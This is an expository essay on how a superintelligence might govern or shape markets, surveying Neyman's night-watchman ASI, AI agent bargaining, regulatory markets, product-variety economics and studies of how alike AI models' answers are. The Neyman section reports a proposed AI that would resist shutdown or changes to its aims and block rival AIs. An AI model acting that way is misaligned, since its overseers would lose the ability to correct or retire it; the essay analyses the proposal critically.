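Neyman, in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025), considers a single superintelligence with no equals. He assumes that developers have learned to build AIs they can trust, but that several powers, such as the United States and China, are racing to build a superintelligence and may go to war over it. He proposes that the leading power, or a coalition, build one to maintain world peace. He names it after the night-watchman state, popularized by Nozick, which protects people from violence and theft and does little else. Neyman's superintelligence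 would police countries, which would still deal with ordinary crimes themselves and presumably still run or license schools.

Its duties would be to:

- stop invasions, genocides and large-scale bioterrorism, first by warning the aggressor and then, if necessary, by destroying its weapons without injuring anyone;
- observe the world closely enough to notice such threats, while intruding as little as possible;
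- prevent anyone from building an AI that could threaten its ability to keep the peace;
- resist attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except by a procedure agreed beforehand;
- stop countries from claiming large parts of space too early;
- prevent permanent lock-in, such as a dictatorship that AI keeps in power for ever;
- prevent extortion and other underhanded tactics when countries negotiate.

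The list is long for a minimal authority, and some of its terms are hard to define. One commenter wrote that most negotiating tactics are underhanded in some sense, because they use whatever leverage one side has over the other.

The watchman would limit rival systems by blocking the training of dangerous ones or by auditing them. Neyman does not want this to cap other AIs' capabilities permanently. The watchman would keep improving itself, and as it grew stronger it could consider stronger rivals safe. He suggests it might earn the resources for this in the world economy. It would then be a provider as well as an enforcer of rules, and would decide how capable its competitors could become.

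Neyman argues for limiting space claims by imagining a treaty in which England, in 1700, gave the other great powers all of its claims in Canada in return for the Milky Way outside the Earth. He thinks nobody should honour that treaty today, because the powers of 1700 could not speak for later generations and did not understand how much they were giving up. He would have the watchman stop a country that sent out probes to settle the space it claimed. He has no detailed account of when parts of space should become available, so someone would have to decide that later.

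Neyman suggests that a panel of humans, AIs or both could settle disputes about what the rules mean. The watchman could instead simulate a particular panel and do what its members would have agreed, or work out a fair bargain between the world powers in proportion to their strength. A simulated panel would be convenient, but it would exist only inside the watchman, whose powers it would be defining. A bargain in proportion to strength would favour whichever powers were strong when the dispute arose.

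The major powers would have to reach a consensus to change the watchman's duties or retire it. Neyman does not want the rules to name the United States or China, since neither may matter much in a hundred years. The rules would then need a test for what counts as a major power, and countries near the line would care a great deal about its wording.

Neyman hopes the watchman would decide so little that it would lock in almost nothing. Like the stable rules Yudkowsky imagined, it is meant to leave room for people to work out the rest. But he thinks the founders might have to exempt an invasion of Taiwan to get China to agree, an exemption he would regret. A commenter asked what the watchman would do if China sent police to Taiwan to arrest people, or if a government began killing a regional minority that then tried to secede. To decide such cases, the watchman would need a view about who rightfully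 governs a territory.

### What replaces war as the fallback

The first commenter on Neyman's post raised a problem that would arise even if everyone agreed on what counts as aggression. Countries negotiate today knowing they can go to war as a last resort. If the watchman rules out war, the terms they agree on will depend on what happens instead when talks fail. The commenter thought that on Earth the fallback could reasonably be present property rights without war, but in space nobody owns anything yet.

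Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose two countries can gain 100 between them by developing an asteroid together, and that they split equally whatever the deal adds to their fallbacks. If country A would get *a* without a deal and country B would get *b*, then A's share of the 100 is

50 + (*a* − *b*)/2.

Suppose the watchman lets the first country to arrive keep what it can use, and without a deal A would get 60 and B nothing. A then ends up with 80 after bargaining. If neither country may touch the asteroid without the other's consent, both get nothing without a deal, and A ends up with 50. If the rule divides mining rights by population, so that without a deal A would get 10 and B 50, A ends up with 30. The countries sign freely in each case and the watchman never allocates the asteroid, but A's share ranges from 30 to 80 depending on the watchman's default rule.

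Romer and Rosenthal found this same power in Oregon's school budgets. It also makes the watchman harder to create. The commenter pointed out that a country might oppose any version whose fallback left it worse off than it expected to be without a watchman. The founders might then have to settle the ownership of space at the start, although Neyman wanted to leave such questions to wiser people later.

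### Coase's argument about bargaining

The proposals so far would keep people from attacking or robbing one another, but most conflicts between neighbours are milder, such as those over noise, traffic and smoke. Governments usually handle these with general rules. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), Krier hopes AI could let people settle many of them themselves. Krier works on AI policy at Google DeepMind and wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

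He starts from an argument by the economist Ronald Coase. Suppose evening rehearsals are worth 500 a month to the orchestra school. A nurse next door sleeps before her night shifts, and the noise would be as bad for her as losing 300 a month. If she has a right to quiet, the school can pay her 400 to accept the noise, and both are better off. If the school has a right to make noise, she would offer at most 300 for quiet, and the school would refuse. The orchestra rehearses in both cases, and the law affects only whether the nurse gets paid.

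In practice, bargaining has costs, which economists call transaction costs. People have to find each other, agree on terms and make sure everyone keeps to them. If the same harm fell on 100 neighbours, at 3 each, the deal would still be worth 200 more than it cost them. But if negotiating with each neighbour cost 5, the talks would cost 500, and nobody would start them. According to Krier, governments impose blunt rules largely because such costs have made private deals impractical.

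### Personal agents that bargain

Krier imagines that everyone has an AI agent that knows their preferences and can bargain with millions of other agents almost instantly. If a child has asthma, her parents' agent asks for a high fee from diesel trucks using their street. A delivery company's agent then compares the fee with the cost of another route. When a woman in labour needs to reach the hospital, her neighbours' agents waive the fee.

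A single neighbour could still hold up a deal that needs everyone's consent. Krier proposes a bargaining club to prevent this. When a developer wants to build in a neighbourhood, each homeowner privately states the lowest payment they would accept, and software combines the answers into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. He argues that nobody would gain by exaggerating, because they all receive the same price and an inflated figure might make the deal fail.

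Whether he is right depends on how the software sets the price. Suppose three owners would accept 10, 20 and 60, the developer would pay up to 100 to each, and the club asks the developer to pay every owner the highest figure that any of them states. The third owner can say 90, and all three will receive 90 instead of 60. If the developer had to name a price first, the owners could not raise it this way. So even a voluntary club needs a rule that affects who gets what. Krier adds rules against obstruction, such as taxing owners on the values they claim and making a coalition that blocks a project compensate those who lose as a result.

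Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, survey research that gives reasons for caution about such agents:

- Agents may misread what people want. In a large market the mistakes cancel out if they are independent and lean in no particular direction, but if agents share a bias, prices stop reflecting what people want.
- Pricing algorithms have learned to keep prices high without anyone telling them to collude, both in experiments and in German petrol stations after 2017.
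- People might instruct their agents to drive ever harder bargains. If two agents share a gain of 100 and each holds out for 60, there is no deal.

In a model by Liang, AI copies of people search for partners on their behalf. A copy can search an unlimited population, but it represents its owner with small errors. When a good match depends on enough different qualities, people do better by meeting two others in person than by relying on their copies. For example, a mother looking for families to found a school with might learn more from two conversations than from her copy's search of the whole region.

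Krier warns against picturing advanced AI as one all-knowing mind and expects many specialized agents instead. If a single superintelligence ran the agents of all 10,000 families, it would be on both sides of every bargain. It might still find better deals than the families could, but the prices would come from its own estimates of what each side wanted, and no family would have an independent adviser.

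### Who starts with which rights

Krier admits that people cannot begin bargaining until they know what they already have a right to. The initial allocation of rights, he writes, "is a constitutional choice, not a technicality". It determines who ends up richer, and it can also change the outcome. Suppose the nurse can spare only 300 a month but would not accept less than 600 to give up her sleep. If she starts with the right to quiet, the school's 500 is too little and the evenings stay quiet. If the school starts with the right to make noise, she cannot afford to stop it.

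Krier would start with the rights that centuries of court decisions have established, and leave changes to democratic politics, which agents could help improve. He would also separate matters that people settle by paying from those on which everyone has an equal vote. For instance, the market would settle delivery routes, and a vote might settle a neighbourhood's character. Somebody has to decide whether a new school is a matter for the market or for a vote. A rich family could outbid the rest of the village for a building in the market, but would have no more votes than anyone else.

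He describes the remaining rules as nested layers, like Russian dolls. The law is the outermost layer, and no agent may help its user break it. Within the law, companies offer agents on their own terms, and users who dislike the terms can switch to another provider. The individual is the innermost layer, and her agent should serve her as faithfully as the other two layers allow. People and companies create the options, while the state defines property, enforces contracts and forbids some things no matter what anyone would pay, such as making a pathogen that could cause a pandemic.

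Krier suggests public credits for agents, modeled on Sweden's school vouchers, to keep the poor from losing every bargain. He sees that officials who decided which services deserved credits would be planning people's lives again, so he also considers giving everyone a basic allowance of computing power to use as they like. He concedes a harder problem, which is that a state enforcing everyone else's contracts can break its own, with no court above it. He hopes that public records and automated audits would discourage this. They would probably restrain a superintelligence less than a government if the superintelligence also ran the audits.

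### Agent economies that grow or that someone builds

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) classifies the kind of economy that Krier describes by its origin and its boundary. The origin is emergent if the economy arises as people adopt AI agents, and intentional if someone builds it for a purpose. The boundary is permeable if money and problems pass easily between the agents' economy and the human one, and otherwise impermeable. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, think the world is heading for an emergent and highly permeable agent economy, in which AI agents join the existing markets.

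An intentional economy does not have to be a constructed order, since whoever sets up the market can leave its prices and products to the agents. The classification is more useful for showing what happens if nobody decides how to set up the market. In 2010, automated traders helped cause a sudden crash in American share prices. Tomašev and colleagues fear that agents could cause a similar crash across a permeable boundary. They suggest partial barriers, such as giving agents a separate currency and having humans oversee its exchange for ordinary money.

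No company or country can set the boundary alone, because it depends on what all of them do. A superintelligence with authority over everyone could set it at once. That would solve the coordination problem, but it would also put one decision-maker in charge of which human purchases an agent could make.

Tomašev and colleagues also consider what people should start with. They adapt the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's idea of an auction in which everyone bids for resources with the same amount of currency. In Dworkin's sense, the result is fair if nobody would prefer someone else's goods and leftover currency to their own. In the region, each family's agent could receive the same number of credits to bid for buildings, teachers' time and computing power.

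Families with equal credits would still get unequal results, because an agent that bids more skilfully gets more for the same credits. The researchers cite experiments in which more capable agents negotiated better deals for their users. The auction also leaves out people who have no agent or do not want one, so somebody would have to look after their interests in another way.

### Matters that every proposal has to settle

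Each proposal settles some matters in advance and leaves others to a later authority.

| Matter | Nozick | Hanson | Neyman | Krier | Tomašev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting holdings | What people have justly acquired | Existing property | Roughly today's borders; space stays closed for now | Existing legal rights, with help for the poor | Possibly equal credits |
| What counts as harm | Violating rights, but not merely offending people | Theft, violence and other predation | Invasion, mass killing, extortion | What the law forbids; much else has a price | Fraud, exploitation and financial contagion, among others |
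| Entry | Anyone may found a community; members decide whom to admit | Capable, law-abiding AIs are welcome | No AI that threatens the watchman | Any provider within the law | Agents may need credentials and registration |
| Exit | A right to leave; debts unresolved | Not discussed | Not discussed | Users may switch providers | Oversight of money leaving the agent economy |
| Children | Must learn of alternatives; method unresolved | People should raise them to obey the law | Not discussed | Not discussed as choosers | Not discussed |
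| Enforcement | A central authority of unspecified form | Shared law; enforcer unspecified | The watchman | The state and its courts | Regulators and technical safeguards |
| Amendment | Must stay voluntary; details open | Not discussed | Consensus of major powers | Democratic politics | Safeguards must adapt; who decides is open |

Existing arrangements would remain in place for anything a proposal does not cover. Neyman does not discuss leaving a country, so under his watchman a person's freedom to leave would still depend on border guards.

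The row on children matters most for the region, because its schools exist for them. Nozick's filter depends on people leaving communities they dislike, but a six-year-old cannot change schools unless her parents agree. If a school teaches its pupils that all other schools are dangerous, and their parents approve, nobody leaves and the filter never removes the school. Somebody then has to decide whether this teaching is a harm, and at what age a pupil may leave against her parents' wishes. A pupil who has to wait until 18 will have finished school before she can use the right, but some parents will see a limit of 12 as an attack on their religion.

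Even a superintelligence that founded no schools would have to answer such questions or choose someone else to answer them. Krier would leave most of them to voters, who could set an age and change it later.

### Letting the rule-makers compete

Perhaps several rule-makers could compete, as schools do. Hadfield and Clark propose something close to this for AI companies in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Governments would require each company to buy regulation from a private regulator, which could be a business or a charity. Companies could choose their regulator and switch to another. The regulators would write detailed requirements, monitor the companies and invent tools for doing so, which Hadfield and Clark think governments develop too slowly.

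On its own, letting companies choose their regulator would encourage them to pick the most lenient one. Hadfield and Clark have governments license the regulators and set the outcomes they must achieve, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. A regulator that misses its target can lose its licence. Regulators compete on cost and convenience, but not on how well they protect the public. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), an earlier version of the proposal, includes the same condition.

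In one example, a government wants to stop advanced AI models from helping terrorists build biological weapons. It licenses companies that attack the models to find weaknesses, and every developer must hire one. Each company chooses its own tests, but a group of experts decides what counts as "high confidence" that a model is safe and whether the tests justify it.

Hadfield and Clark keep governments in this role because they think some decisions belong to the public. Engineers could safely write the standards for screw threads and steam boilers because people agreed on the aims, such as preventing boiler explosions. But people disagree about what makes an AI system biased, and private standard-setters do not answer to voters. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which draws heavily on their work, puts more weight on the chance that competing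 bodies will discover new ways to govern with the help of AI.

The government might require the region's schools to ensure that 95% of ten-year-olds can read a set text. One inspectorate could test pupils, another could sit in on lessons, and a third could interview parents. Each school would hire whichever inspectorate suited it. The region would then have several sets of detailed rules, and schools could switch inspectorates if one set was clumsy. But the government would still set the reading target, and even a school that cared only about music would have to meet it.

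Under this arrangement, a superintelligence gives up control over methods but keeps control over results. If it wanted an orchestra school in every town, it could require that outcome, and competition among the inspectorates would then help carry out its plan.

The governments that license the regulators could also compete to some extent. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven regulators that check whether facial recognition works equally well for different groups. Three audit the training data, three test the results, and one uses panels resembling juries. One country licenses all seven, a second rejects the juries, and a third rejects the data audits. A company that hires a data auditor can sell in the first two countries, while a company that hires one of the testers can sell in all three. Countries keep their own standards, but a country that is too demanding may lose business.

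Competition between countries needs rules. Someone has to stop one country from invading another to impose its standards, and people can choose between countries only if someone lets them move. One commenter on Neyman's post proposed several watchmen with separate territories, so that people could move to the one they preferred. A watchman that closed its borders would end the competition unless some higher authority could open them. Adding more levels of authority does not solve this problem, because competitors at each level still need someone to decide who may compete and to keep them from using force.

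The regress stops at an authority that people cannot replace by choosing a competitor, though they may still be able to control it in another way. Voters can remove members of their national legislature, for example, even though they cannot choose a different legislature without emigrating. In Hadfield and Clark's proposal, the last licensor is a government, which in a democracy answers to the people who live under its rules. Neyman's watchman would answer to the major powers, and any one of them could block its retirement, since that would take a consensus.

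## What range of options competing providers supply

Suppose anyone who meets the rules for new schools may open one. The region's 10,000 families will then have whatever schools founders find worthwhile to run. Competition may turn up ideas that no planner would have had, as Hayek argued. But a founder has to cover her costs, and a school that some families would love may not bring in enough money. Economists have studied for nearly a century how well the products sellers choose to offer match those that would do buyers the most good.

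### Why competitors crowd together

*Stability in Competition* (Hotelling, 1929) studies two sellers who choose where to stand along a line, such as a street. The line can also represent a range of tastes. Suppose the region's families, each with one child, are spread evenly along a scale from 0 (very strict schooling) to 100 (very free schooling), and each picks the school nearest to its taste. Schools at 25 and 75 would enrol 5,000 pupils each, and families would be 12.5 points from their ideal on average.

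If the first school moved to 74, it would be the nearest school for every family below 74.5 and would enrol 7,450 pupils. The second school could then gain pupils by jumping to the other side of the first. Once both schools are at 50, neither can gain by moving. Each has 5,000 pupils again, but the average family is now 25 points from its ideal. Hotelling saw the same convergence in many industries, and *Hotelling's Law* quotes his complaint about an "undue tendency for competitors to imitate each other".

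Prices can undo this result. If two identical schools stand at 50, families go to the cheaper one, so both have to cut their fees until they barely cover their costs. A school that moves away can charge more to the families it suits best. D'Aspremont, Gabszewicz and Thisse (1979), in *On Hotelling's "Stability in Competition"*, showed that no pair of prices is stable in Hotelling's model when the two sellers are too close together, so his argument doesn't establish where they will settle.

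Crowding is therefore most likely where sellers cannot compete on price. The region's schools would be in this position if a public fund paid the same sum for every child and banned extra charges. Such a rule could push them all towards the middle, even if it looked neutral between kinds of school.

### Worthwhile options that nobody makes

Whether a product exists depends largely on its fixed cost, which is what it costs to create before anyone buys it. *Monopolistic Competition and Optimum Product Diversity* (Dixit and Stiglitz, 1977) gives the basic test: a product is worth making if its revenue plus its consumer surplus covers its cost. Sellers count only the revenue, not the consumer surplus, which is the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they do pay.

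Suppose 40 people value a new product, such as a recorded course in an uncommon language, at amounts spread evenly from 0 to 10. The course costs 120 to create, and extra copies cost nothing. At a price of *p*, 40 − 4*p* people buy it, so the revenue is

*p*(40 − 4*p*).

The seller's most profitable single price is 5, at which 20 people would buy the course and revenue would be 100. The course costs 120 to make, so nobody makes it. Yet if it were free, it would be worth 200 to the 40 people, which is 80 more than it cost. Of the 100 in value that the seller can't collect, 50 would go to the 20 buyers as consumer surplus, and the other 50 is what the course would be worth to the 20 people who won't pay 5.

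How much a seller can collect also depends on how much people's valuations differ. If all 40 people valued another course at 3.1, a seller could charge 3.1, collect 124 and make a small profit. The market would then supply a course worth 124 and leave out one worth 200. The economist Michael Spence had similarly concluded in 1976 that markets are biased against products whose sellers can collect only a small part of their value.

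Whether a seller creates the course also depends on the size of the group. With *n* people instead of 40, the seller's maximum revenue is 2.5*n*, and the value of a free course is 5*n*. The course is worth creating for any group larger than 24, but a seller needs at least 48 people to break even, so groups in between go without. If the cost of creating a course fell from 120 to 30, those thresholds would fall to 6 and 12. Many more small groups could then get a course, but a seller would still need twice as many people as it takes to make the course worth creating.

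A superintelligence that itself sold the course could close the gap in another way. Dixit and Stiglitz note that a market can reach the best outcome if sellers can charge each buyer a different price. If the superintelligence knew exactly what the course was worth to each of the 40 people, it could charge each of them that amount, collect 200 in total and make the course. But the buyers would be no better off than if the course did not exist.

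### Copies that pay for themselves

Markets can also supply too much of the same thing. Suppose an existing course brings in 300, and another company spends 120 on an identical copy and takes half the revenue. The second company makes a profit of 30 on revenue of 150, all from sales that the first company would otherwise have made. Unless the price falls, buyers gain nothing, and the 120 is wasted.

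When a newcomer makes existing firms sell less, entry is worth more to the newcomer than to society. Mankiw and Whinston's *Free entry and social inefficiency* identifies this as a general cause of excessive entry.

Both failures can occur in the same market, with companies copying the popular course while nobody makes the one in the uncommon language. This is why, as Dixit and Stiglitz found, it is not obvious in general whether a market will supply too many kinds of product or too few. Lancaster's *The Economics of Product Variety* points out that producing fewer kinds of a product usually makes each unit cheaper, so even an ideal planner would not supply every kind that somebody wanted.

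### What happened when radio stations merged

American commercial radio is a good place to look for these effects because listeners pay nothing and an industry directory sorts stations into formats such as country, jazz and classical. In *Do Mergers Increase Product Variety?*, Berry and Waldfogel (2001) studied how having fewer station owners affects the range of formats.

Examples based on Hotelling's line, a model that places stations and listeners along a line of tastes, show that theory alone cannot settle whether competing owners or a single owner would offer more variety. In one example, two rival stations both broadcast to the middle of the audience. A single owner of both would move them to the quarter points, which would give listeners more variety and raise each station's profit by more than 80%. In another example with different costs, a single owner would close one of three stations.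 In a third, the owner would keep two stations just close enough together that no newcomer could make a profit between them.

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 raised the number of stations that one company could own in a local market from three or four to between five and eight, with the highest limits in the largest markets. Berry and Waldfogel used this change as a test, comparing 243 markets in 1993 and 1997.

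| Stations received in 1993 | Markets | Owners, 1993 to 1997 | Stations, 1993 to 1997 | Formats, 1993 to 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 | 55 | 10.3 to 10.0 | 11.3 to 15.3 | 7.6 to 10.4 |
| 15 to 29 | 149 | 18.8 to 15.2 | 21.2 to 24.7 | 11.6 to 15.0 |
| 30 or more | 39 | 29.7 to 20.7 | 35.9 to 37.0 | 16.2 to 20.4 |
| All | 243 | 18.6 to 14.9 | 21.3 to 24.5 | 11.5 to 14.8 |

The number of formats rose even in the smallest markets, where hardly any owners disappeared, so the overall rise is weak evidence about the effect of mergers. Comparing markets gives better evidence. The largest markets lost nine owners on average and gained the most formats, although they gained the fewest stations.

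Berry and Waldfogel used the legal limits on radio station ownership to isolate the effect of mergers, and estimated that each lost owner added about 0.15 formats. The average market lost 3.7 owners and gained 3.4 formats, so this effect explains only about half a format of the gain. Even this effect disappeared when they used 1989 data for 158 of the markets to account for earlier trends. Their finding that mergers increased the number of formats *per station* held up much better.

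Owners also seem to have left few gaps for newcomers to fill. Of the pairs of stations that shared an owner and a market, 28% had similar but not identical formats, compared with 18% of all pairs. Shared expertise or joint advertising sales may explain some of this difference. Two formats may also differ less than their names suggest, since 14 of the top 30 songs on rock stations were also in the top 30 on alternative stations.

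Sweeting (2010), in *The Effects of Mergers on Product Positioning*, found that when music radio companies bought competing stations, they made those stations more different from each other but more like other companies' stations. Total variety did not increase, and the merged stations took listeners from rivals in the same format.

Neither study suggests that having more owners reliably increases variety. A superintelligence that limited each founder to one school would have no good reason to expect the limit to widen the range of schools.

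Radio may have had too many stations. In *Optimal Product Variety in Radio Markets*, Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel estimate that a planner who cared only about stations and advertisers would close 50% to 60% of the stations in most formats. The estimate leaves out listeners' losses, which could be large.

### Which groups get fewer options

The average number of radio formats can hide large differences between listeners. *Preference Externalities* (Waldfogel, 2003) studied 247 American radio markets and found that larger markets offer more stations, so listeners benefit from living among people who share their tastes. Black and white listeners have sharply different tastes, as do Hispanic and non-Hispanic listeners, so each additional listener mostly benefits others in the same group. The effect on other groups is much smaller and not always positive.

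A seller with fixed costs, such as the provider of the language course, needs enough buyers to cover them, so what one person can get depends on how many others want it. *Race and radio* (2001) adds that radio stations earn their money from advertising. A format for a small audience may be worth far more to its listeners than it costs and still bring in too little from advertisers.

A larger group can even make a smaller one worse off. *Who Benefits Whom in Daily Newspaper Markets?* points out that markets with fixed costs deliver only what substantial groups want, although people usually expect markets to avoid the tyranny of the majority. Suppose a city can support only one daily newspaper. As the majority grows, the newspaper has more reason to write for it, and the minority may lose the coverage it used to have.

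Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel (2016), in *Fixed Costs and the Product Market Treatment of Preference Minorities*, estimated how strong this bias is. They found that a planner would choose the stations the market supplied only if the planner counted a white listener's benefit two to three times as heavily as a black listener's. Fixed costs and group sizes can produce such a bias even if nobody wants to treat black listeners worse.

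Suppose a school in the region needs 200 pupils to cover its costs. A language minority with 250 children in one town could have its own school, while one with 150 could not. A third minority might have 600 children but no school because they are spread across twelve towns. The rules would treat all three groups alike, but only the first would have the option of being taught in its own language.

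### How alike AI models' answers are

AI could cut many of these fixed costs, and people already get advice, lesson plans and ideas from AI models. By late 2026 at least ten companies had released language models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Mistral, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. There are many more models than developers. One 2025 research project alone collected answers from 43 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. But one company often releases several models and others adapt them, so people have fewer independent sources than the number of models suggests.

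*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) concluded that different models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. Jiang and colleagues took 100 such requests from real chatbot conversations and had each model answer each one 50 times. Software converted every answer into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings, and used the lists to score how alike two answers were. Across the 25 models they report in detail, the average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers.

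Some overlaps were word for word. When asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, models from DeepSeek and OpenAI both produced phrases such as "with bold, eye-catching". Most answers to a request for a metaphor about time compared time to a river.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that randomly paired answers make a poor comparison because they mostly concern different subjects, so any two sensible answers to one request will look alike by comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored about 0.7 for similarity, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues had emphasized. In the original data, answers to the same request passed 0.8 two to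 three times as often. Some unexplained similarity therefore remains, but much less than the first comparison suggested.

Their own test used 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Of 750 answers, 604 compared time to a river, while others compared it to sculptors, pickpockets, trains and glaciers. People have also compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither team measured how much human answers vary. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers, but suspected that AI had written most of the ones they received.

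Jiang and colleagues had 25 people judge each answer. The judges often disagreed about which of two answers was better, so there is probably a market for different answers. Automated graders, which developers use in training, matched human ratings less well when people disagreed or liked several answers about equally. Competition between developers may not produce much variety if they train their models with graders that favour one answer where people would accept many.

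Users can get some variety by asking for it. In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment, telling a model to write as a poet who avoids clichés made its answers differ much more by the software's measure. Among answers with a clear idea, the most common idea appeared less often, but the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise. People who ask an ordinary question still mostly get the common answer, the river, and many will never learn that a different question would have produced a less common one, such as a glacier.

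### Whether competition makes AI output more varied

Raghavan (2024) argues in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* that competitors have a reason to avoid the obvious answer. In the model, producers use AI to make things of various types, and a producer earns less when others make the same type.

Suppose two founders each choose between a science school worth 3 and an orchestra school worth 2, without knowing what the other will choose. If both choose the same kind, they split its value. If the other founder chooses science with probability *p*, a science school is worth 3(1 − *p*/2) on average, and an orchestra school is worth 2(1 − (1 − *p*)/2). The two are equal when *p* = 4/5, so in equilibrium each founder chooses science four times out of five.

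If both always chose science, the region would get a value of 3. At *p* = 4/5 the expected value is 3.6, and at *p* = 3/5, which is best for the region if the founders choose independently, it is 3.8. Raghavan proves that, in general, stronger competition makes producers more varied, but still less varied than would be best for society. The value at equilibrium is always at least half the best attainable value.

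The founders could do better still by opening one school of each kind, for a total of 5. They would not need a planner for that if a public notice board showed the second founder the first one's choice, because she would prefer an orchestra school worth 2 to half of a science school, worth 1.5. The notice board would fail if the science school were worth 5, because half of it would then be worth 2.5 and the second founder would also open a science school.

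Raghavan tested the theory with Scattergories, a game in which players name something in a category that starts with a given letter, ideally something nobody else names. The players were copies of six small language models, with up to 15 in a game, and they could adjust how random their answers were. As the number of players rose, the best strategies became more random. Meta's Llama 3.1 gave a valid answer 92% of the time when it played alone, compared with 68% for Microsoft's Phi 3.5. Yet Phi did better in games with many players because it had a wider range of valid answers. For every pair of models, neither displaced the other when the game was large enough.

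A second test used four image generators to design app icons. The generator whose icons were closest to the target images on average did not take the whole market, because other generators' icons were sometimes closer. As more producers competed, the icons became more varied, though less so than would have been best.

In the word game, switching models changed the answers much more than rewording the request did. This seems to conflict with Jiang and colleagues' description of models as all sounding alike, but the two projects measured different things. Models can have the same most likely answer and still differ in their second and third most likely answers, which matter mainly to people who lose by giving the same answer as others.

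Many users lose nothing when others get similar answers. Raghavan gives the example of teachers who use AI to write homework problems. If similar problem sets do them no harm, competition gives them no reason to vary the problems, though it would if some teachers published their solutions and pupils began copying them. Likewise, a family that asks an AI what kind of school to found is no worse off if a family two hundred miles away gets the same advice, so the region could fill up with similar schools without anyone having a reason to ask for something else.

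### Strong newcomers and shared leanings

Competition between AI developers has not made their models interchangeable so far. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) examines how people rank models and which ones they use, and finds that more models now compete near the top and usage has spread across more developers. Developers improve fastest in the areas where they lag, such as coding or mathematics, but keep some of their particular strengths. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (2026) adds that models with similar test scores still differ in style, caution and initiative, so they are imperfect substitutes.

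A very good new model could reduce this variety. *Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which two platforms each choose one model to offer. Half of the users are type A and half are type B.

- The first model scores 0.90 with type A and 0.35 with type B.
- The second scores 0.85 with type A and 0.80 with type B.

The two platforms choose different models, so each user can choose the one that suits them better, and the average score is 0.85. Then a third model that is good for nearly everyone becomes available. Both platforms switch to it because it wins them more users, and the average falls to 0.84. The loss is tiny, and the example leaves out prices, but it shows that adding a good option can leave people worse off on average.

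A superintelligence might make people's options more alike even as one provider among several. Suppose it offered an excellent all-round curriculum for any school to use. The founder of every school might adopt it to keep up with the others, and families would then choose among schools that taught much the same thing.

Competition can also offset providers' own aims, if those aims differ enough. According to *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026), earlier work proved that a user can get exactly what she wants even if no provider shares her aims, provided her aims match a weighted mix of theirs with no negative weights. For example, a mother who cares about both mathematics and music might do well with two AI advisers if one tries to sell mathematics lessons and the other music lessons. If every adviser favours mathematics and she cares only about music, no mix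 of their aims matches hers. The 2026 paper extends the analysis to many different users and finds that markets serve them more easily when providers can tailor their systems to each one.

This result makes similarity between models more worrying than a shortage of metaphors would suggest, because ten developers whose models all lean the same way would protect the mother little more than one would.

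### What a superintelligence could correct

A superintelligence could pay for options that a market leaves out. In the language course example, a subsidy of 25 would be more than enough to make the course profitable. But suppose the superintelligence wants to avoid judging which courses people need, and so offers 25 to anyone who creates a course. A third seller of the popular course would then also enter, because a third of the 300 is 100, and the seller's cost after the subsidy is only 95.

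Each project costs 120 and brings in 100, so the two look the same in their accounts. But the language course would be worth up to 200 to people who have nothing like it, while the third copy adds nothing. To fund the course and refuse the copy, somebody has to decide that the course is a missing option.

Entry rules require the same judgment. The superintelligence could refuse licences to copies, but it would have to decide what counts as a copy. A second orchestra school in a town may be a waste if the first has empty places, but badly needed if the first is full or poorly run. Banning the second school would also remove the first school's main reason to improve.

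A superintelligence could instead pay schools more for pupils from small groups, which would partly offset the bias that Waldfogel found. It would then have to list the groups. Language minorities are easy to identify, but nobody would recognize forty children who would thrive at a forest school as a group until one opened. The superintelligence might find them by studying every child's behaviour, but it would then be deciding what they lacked, much as a menu designer would. It would also have to decide how much weight to give each group, and weighting every child equally is only one of several possibilities.

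The people who want an option could sometimes identify it themselves. Suppose the 40 people interested in the language course agree to two prices. The third who value it most pay 6.67 each, the next third pay 3.33, and the rest pay nothing and go without. This brings in about 133, which covers the cost. But people in the first group would be tempted to claim they belonged in the second. Personal agents like those Krier imagines might negotiate such a deal with little effort, but they could not by themselves make their owners honest.

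A superintelligence could require AI models to vary their answers by default, as developers could do now with a standing instruction. It would still have to choose the instruction. Asking a model to avoid clichés assumes that people lack surprising answers, but someone writing a eulogy may want a familiar image, such as a river.

Making it cheaper for everyone to create things would require much less judgment. If the cost of creating a course fell from 120 to 90, the language course would appear even if nobody in authority had thought of it. A third copy of the popular course would appear too, but a superintelligence with plenty of resources could tolerate some waste in return for leaving the choice to others. It would still have to decide which costs to reduce. Free buildings would help an orchestra school, which needs a hall, but would do little for a school that meets in a forest.

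## Experiments that change the rules of a market or a group

Researchers can test the effect of rules on a class of students or a few hundred AI agents by changing either the rules or the members and keeping the other fixed. These experiments are a small-scale substitute for rerunning the region with the same 10,000 families and different school rules, which nobody can do. If the same rules gave the same result regardless of who took part, writing the rules would be close to choosing the result.

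### How a double auction works

Many of these experiments use a double auction, in which buyers and sellers both name prices, as they do on a stock exchange. Suppose three schools each want a hall for one evening and would pay up to 90, 70 and 40. Three owners each have a hall they could let, at a cost to them of 20, 50 and 80. Nobody knows anyone else's figure.

1. Any school may call out a bid at any time, and any owner may call out an asking price. The first school bids 45, and the first owner asks for 60.
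2. A trade happens when someone accepts a price. The first school raises its bid to 55, and the second owner accepts.
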